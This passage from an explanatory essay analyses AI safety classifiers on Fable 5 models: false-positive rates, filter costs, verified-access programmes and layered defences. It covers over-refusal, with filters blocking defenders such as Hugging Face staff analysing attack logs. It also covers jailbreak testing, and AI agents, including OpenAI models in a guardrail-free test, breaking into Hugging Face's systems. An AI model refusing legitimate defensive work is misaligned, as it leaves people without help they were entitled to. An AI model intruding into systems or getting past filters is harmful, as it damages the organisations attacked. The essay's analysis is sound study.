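At launch, the classifiers were meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also blocked a "large fraction" of the low-risk requests and some of the benign ones. Anthropic calls these probably harmless blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin works because a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a request that the classifier misses is usually harmless too. According to The Hacker News (2026), one outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 with single harmful requests about hacking, and the model complied with none of them.

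Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Much of the burden of the early release therefore fell on biologists and people asking about their own blood tests, while everyone else got the model sooner.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so a false positive only lowers the quality of the answer. The drop may be small for a routine bug and large for the hard problems that people buy the best model to solve.

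False positives rose further in July with the classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on the market, though the company didn't say by how much. It has since reported that the August biology update cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. In the next version, Fable 5.1, the hacking safeguards stepped in about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In early tests, Fable 5.2 cut hacking blocks by another 60% and biology blocks by another 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

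Multiplying these figures would put hacking blocks at about 16% of their July level and biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products.

Some of the reduction in blocks came from changing the rules rather than from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, including the difficult ones that Fable 5 was supposed to avoid, but it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. The change was reasonable because finding flaws is mostly defensive work and the open-weight GLM-5.3 had comparable skills by then. But a fall in blocks doesn't by itself show that a filter has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

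Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, many of the false positives at launch occurred because Anthropic released the model before its classifiers were ready, and a later launch would have avoided them. Others look more permanent. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

### Measured error rates and running costs

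Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters blocked something in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It is also an average over users with very different needs. If a tenth of users met all the blocks, they could have been blocked in nearly half their sessions.

Anthropic has published more precise figures for classifiers that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from early 2025, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to produce the model's answers by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional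 Classifiers*, the second version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% to computation.

The second version is cheap because a probe screens every exchange and sends only the most suspicious, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the exchange. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

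The improvement in false positives is less impressive than the 87% drop Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the technical paper on the new system, Anthropic's researchers also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older type, and the drop from that rate is about a third. They describe the 0.05% as a share of all queries, not only harmless ones, and measured it in December 2025 by running the classifiers in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

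Even so, 0.05% is low. If this system caught 95 of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier example, it would block about 405 harmless ones in a million, or roughly four for each harmful one it caught, instead of 105. The rate is low partly because few people ask about anything close to nerve agents. Many of the millions of people who write code ask about security, so a filter for hacking gets far more borderline requests.

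Customers also lose some privacy. They objected to Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and the company has designed a replacement in which business customers would store the data on their own systems and, by default, their own staff would do any human review. This should satisfy a bank worried about confidential files, but it gives weaker protection against misuse by someone on the review team.

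### When filters stop defenders

Security staff complain that filters stop people who follow the rules while attackers use other tools. Soon after Fable 5's launch, researchers objected that even simple code analysis set off its filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on Developpez.com.

The most concrete case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack by giving the log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished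 in hours what would usually have taken days.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a large security vendor, calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face. It advises companies to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an unrestricted model in reserve.

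Both companies have something to gain from this argument, since Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models and Cisco sells security products. Cisco Talos also goes further than Hugging Face by writing that the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face gives no figure for any delay and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A few days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to Talos, this happened during a test for which OpenAI had removed the guardrails. Because the attacker was not a criminal who had bypassed a filter, we can learn little from the case about what criminals use, but the defenders' problem was real whoever was attacking them.

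Anthropic's own categories support the complaint, because they list log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, which is close to what Hugging Face was doing. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that blocked it, so the filter may not have been Anthropic's. Still, under rules like these, blocking such a request is a mistake. It is hard to avoid because a log of an attack contains the same text whether a defender or an attacker pastes it in.

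### Verified access and its limits

AI companies usually respond by checking who the user is and loosening the filters for known professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and security teams apply for the level that fits their work. The company acknowledges in the same document that its generally available models "block most cyber work". A similar programme for the life sciences gives approved researchers access to the Mythos models, and OpenAI vets security experts in much the same way.

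The base-rate example shows why this makes sense. Suppose that only one in a million requests from vetted professionals is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. The middle filter would then block about 10,500 harmless requests for each harmful one, so a setting that suits the public would be far too strict for them. Members also accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The provider can therefore block less and still have a chance of noticing misuse.

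Vetting helps only people who have applied in time. A small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for approval. Anthropic also limits its programme to customers with paid accounts, though it says everyday secure programming doesn't require membership. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations.

The programmes also give a few companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves well. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that early members had to keep their findings confidential, and that Anthropic relaxed this rule after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed.

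A partial solution is to sell a product that does a specific task instead of selling access to the model. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos, and Pogorelec notes that business customers can use it without joining the verification programme. They get the defensive benefit but can't ask Mythos for anything else. But this works only for tasks the provider anticipated, and emergencies often require other tasks.

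Verified accounts are also more valuable to criminals than ordinary ones. A criminal who takes one over gets looser filters and appears to be the trusted owner, so the provider has to monitor these accounts more closely to catch misuse the filters no longer block.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think better tuning of filters wouldn't fully solve the problem. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

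Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page or the attachment, and the criminal doesn't need to show either to the model. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

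They make the same argument about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. Fable 5 refused nearly all such requests at launch.

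Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The same reasoning supports fixing software before anyone attacks it and having companies that make DNA to order check what each customer is buying. These companies see the actual sequence and the delivery address, information that a chatbot lacks when it answers a general question.

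Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Fake sexual images of adults are a less obvious case, because the model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. Narayanan and Kapoor still think models should refuse all nude images, since wrongly refusing some harmless ones does little damage compared with refusing all emails. This weighs harms the same way as the base-rate example, and it sensibly implies that Grok should refuse to make nude images.

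Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for phishing and similar frauds, where the request looks innocent. It is weaker for requests that reveal their purpose, such as one for working ransomware. It also applies less to the provider than to the model, because the provider may have some of the context the model lacks, such as who the customer is and what else the account has requested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and consider it much easier to review an account's history than to judge one request at a time. Verified access gives the provider more of this context.

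The essay's discussion of biology, written in 2024, has held up less well. It assumes that models mostly repeat information that is easy to find online and that the laboratory work is the hard part. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. The laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices, but it used models from 2025.

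### Downstream defences leak too

People get past downstream defences as well. Some phishing emails reach their targets despite decades of work on scanners. Displacement is also possible, because a buyer whom one DNA company turns away can look for another with laxer checks.

Software repair has the best-documented problems. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, used Mythos to find many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expect that, in the near term, attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. AI speeds up repairs too. Defenders used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to the same article. Filters help here mainly by giving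 defenders more time to make repairs before open-weight models catch up.

Downstream defences also shift costs to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", since everyone has to adapt to what the models can do. A hospital that replaces its old computers because of AI-assisted hacking pays for a risk it didn't create. With a filter, the company that profits from the model pays part of the cost.

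The natural compromise is to use both, so that an attacker must get past the filter and then the downstream defence. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two fail independently. If each stops 90% of attackers and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the same attackers get past both, 10% still get through, as many as with one layer.

Real layers probably lie between these extremes, because some attackers are better than others at everything. Suppose nine attackers in ten are casual and have a 2% chance of getting past any given layer, while the tenth is skilled and has an 82% chance. Each layer then stops 90% of attackers overall, as before. But the share who get past two layers is

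0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

which is nearly seven times the figure for independent layers. The gap widens with a third layer:

| Number of layers | Attackers who succeed, out of 1,000, if failures are independent | If one attacker in ten is skilled | If every layer fails against the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 100 |

When some attackers are skilled, the third layer stops only 13 more people in 1,000, and nearly everyone who gets through is skilled. A company that multiplied the three layers' failure rates together would expect one person in 1,000 to succeed, but 55 would.

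Layers should fail more independently when getting past them takes different skills. Someone who is good at jailbreaking may know nothing about ordering DNA without raising suspicion, so a filter and a check on DNA orders probably work better together than two filters would. But money and patience help against both, so a well-funded group could still get past both.

Some direct evidence comes from a single system. Anthropic's researchers tested pairs of filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. The scores of two classifiers, which read the text, were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, which reads the model's internal computations. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers cost more to run. The researchers had trained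 all of these filters on similar data, so the difference probably came from what each one reads. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison between a filter and a defence outside the model, which would be more useful for deciding where to spend additional money.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and a downstream defence stops 900, so 100 succeed. A filter that stopped half of all attackers, regardless of skill, would cut the successes to 50. Improving the downstream defence until it stopped 95% would do the same, and society should pay for whichever is cheaper. But if the filter stopped only people whom the downstream defence would have stopped anyway, 100 would still succeed, and the money would have done more good if spent on the downstream defence.

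For phishing, money seems better spent on defences that act after the model has responded, since a filter can hardly recognise the request and email scanners already exist. For fake sexual images, filters seem the better investment, because little can protect the victim once someone has made and posted the picture. For pathogens and hacking, it seems wise to pay for both, particularly now that a filter for weapons adds only about 1% to computing costs. Dropping that filter wouldn't pay for many repairs elsewhere, and the company wouldn't have to spend the savings on them.
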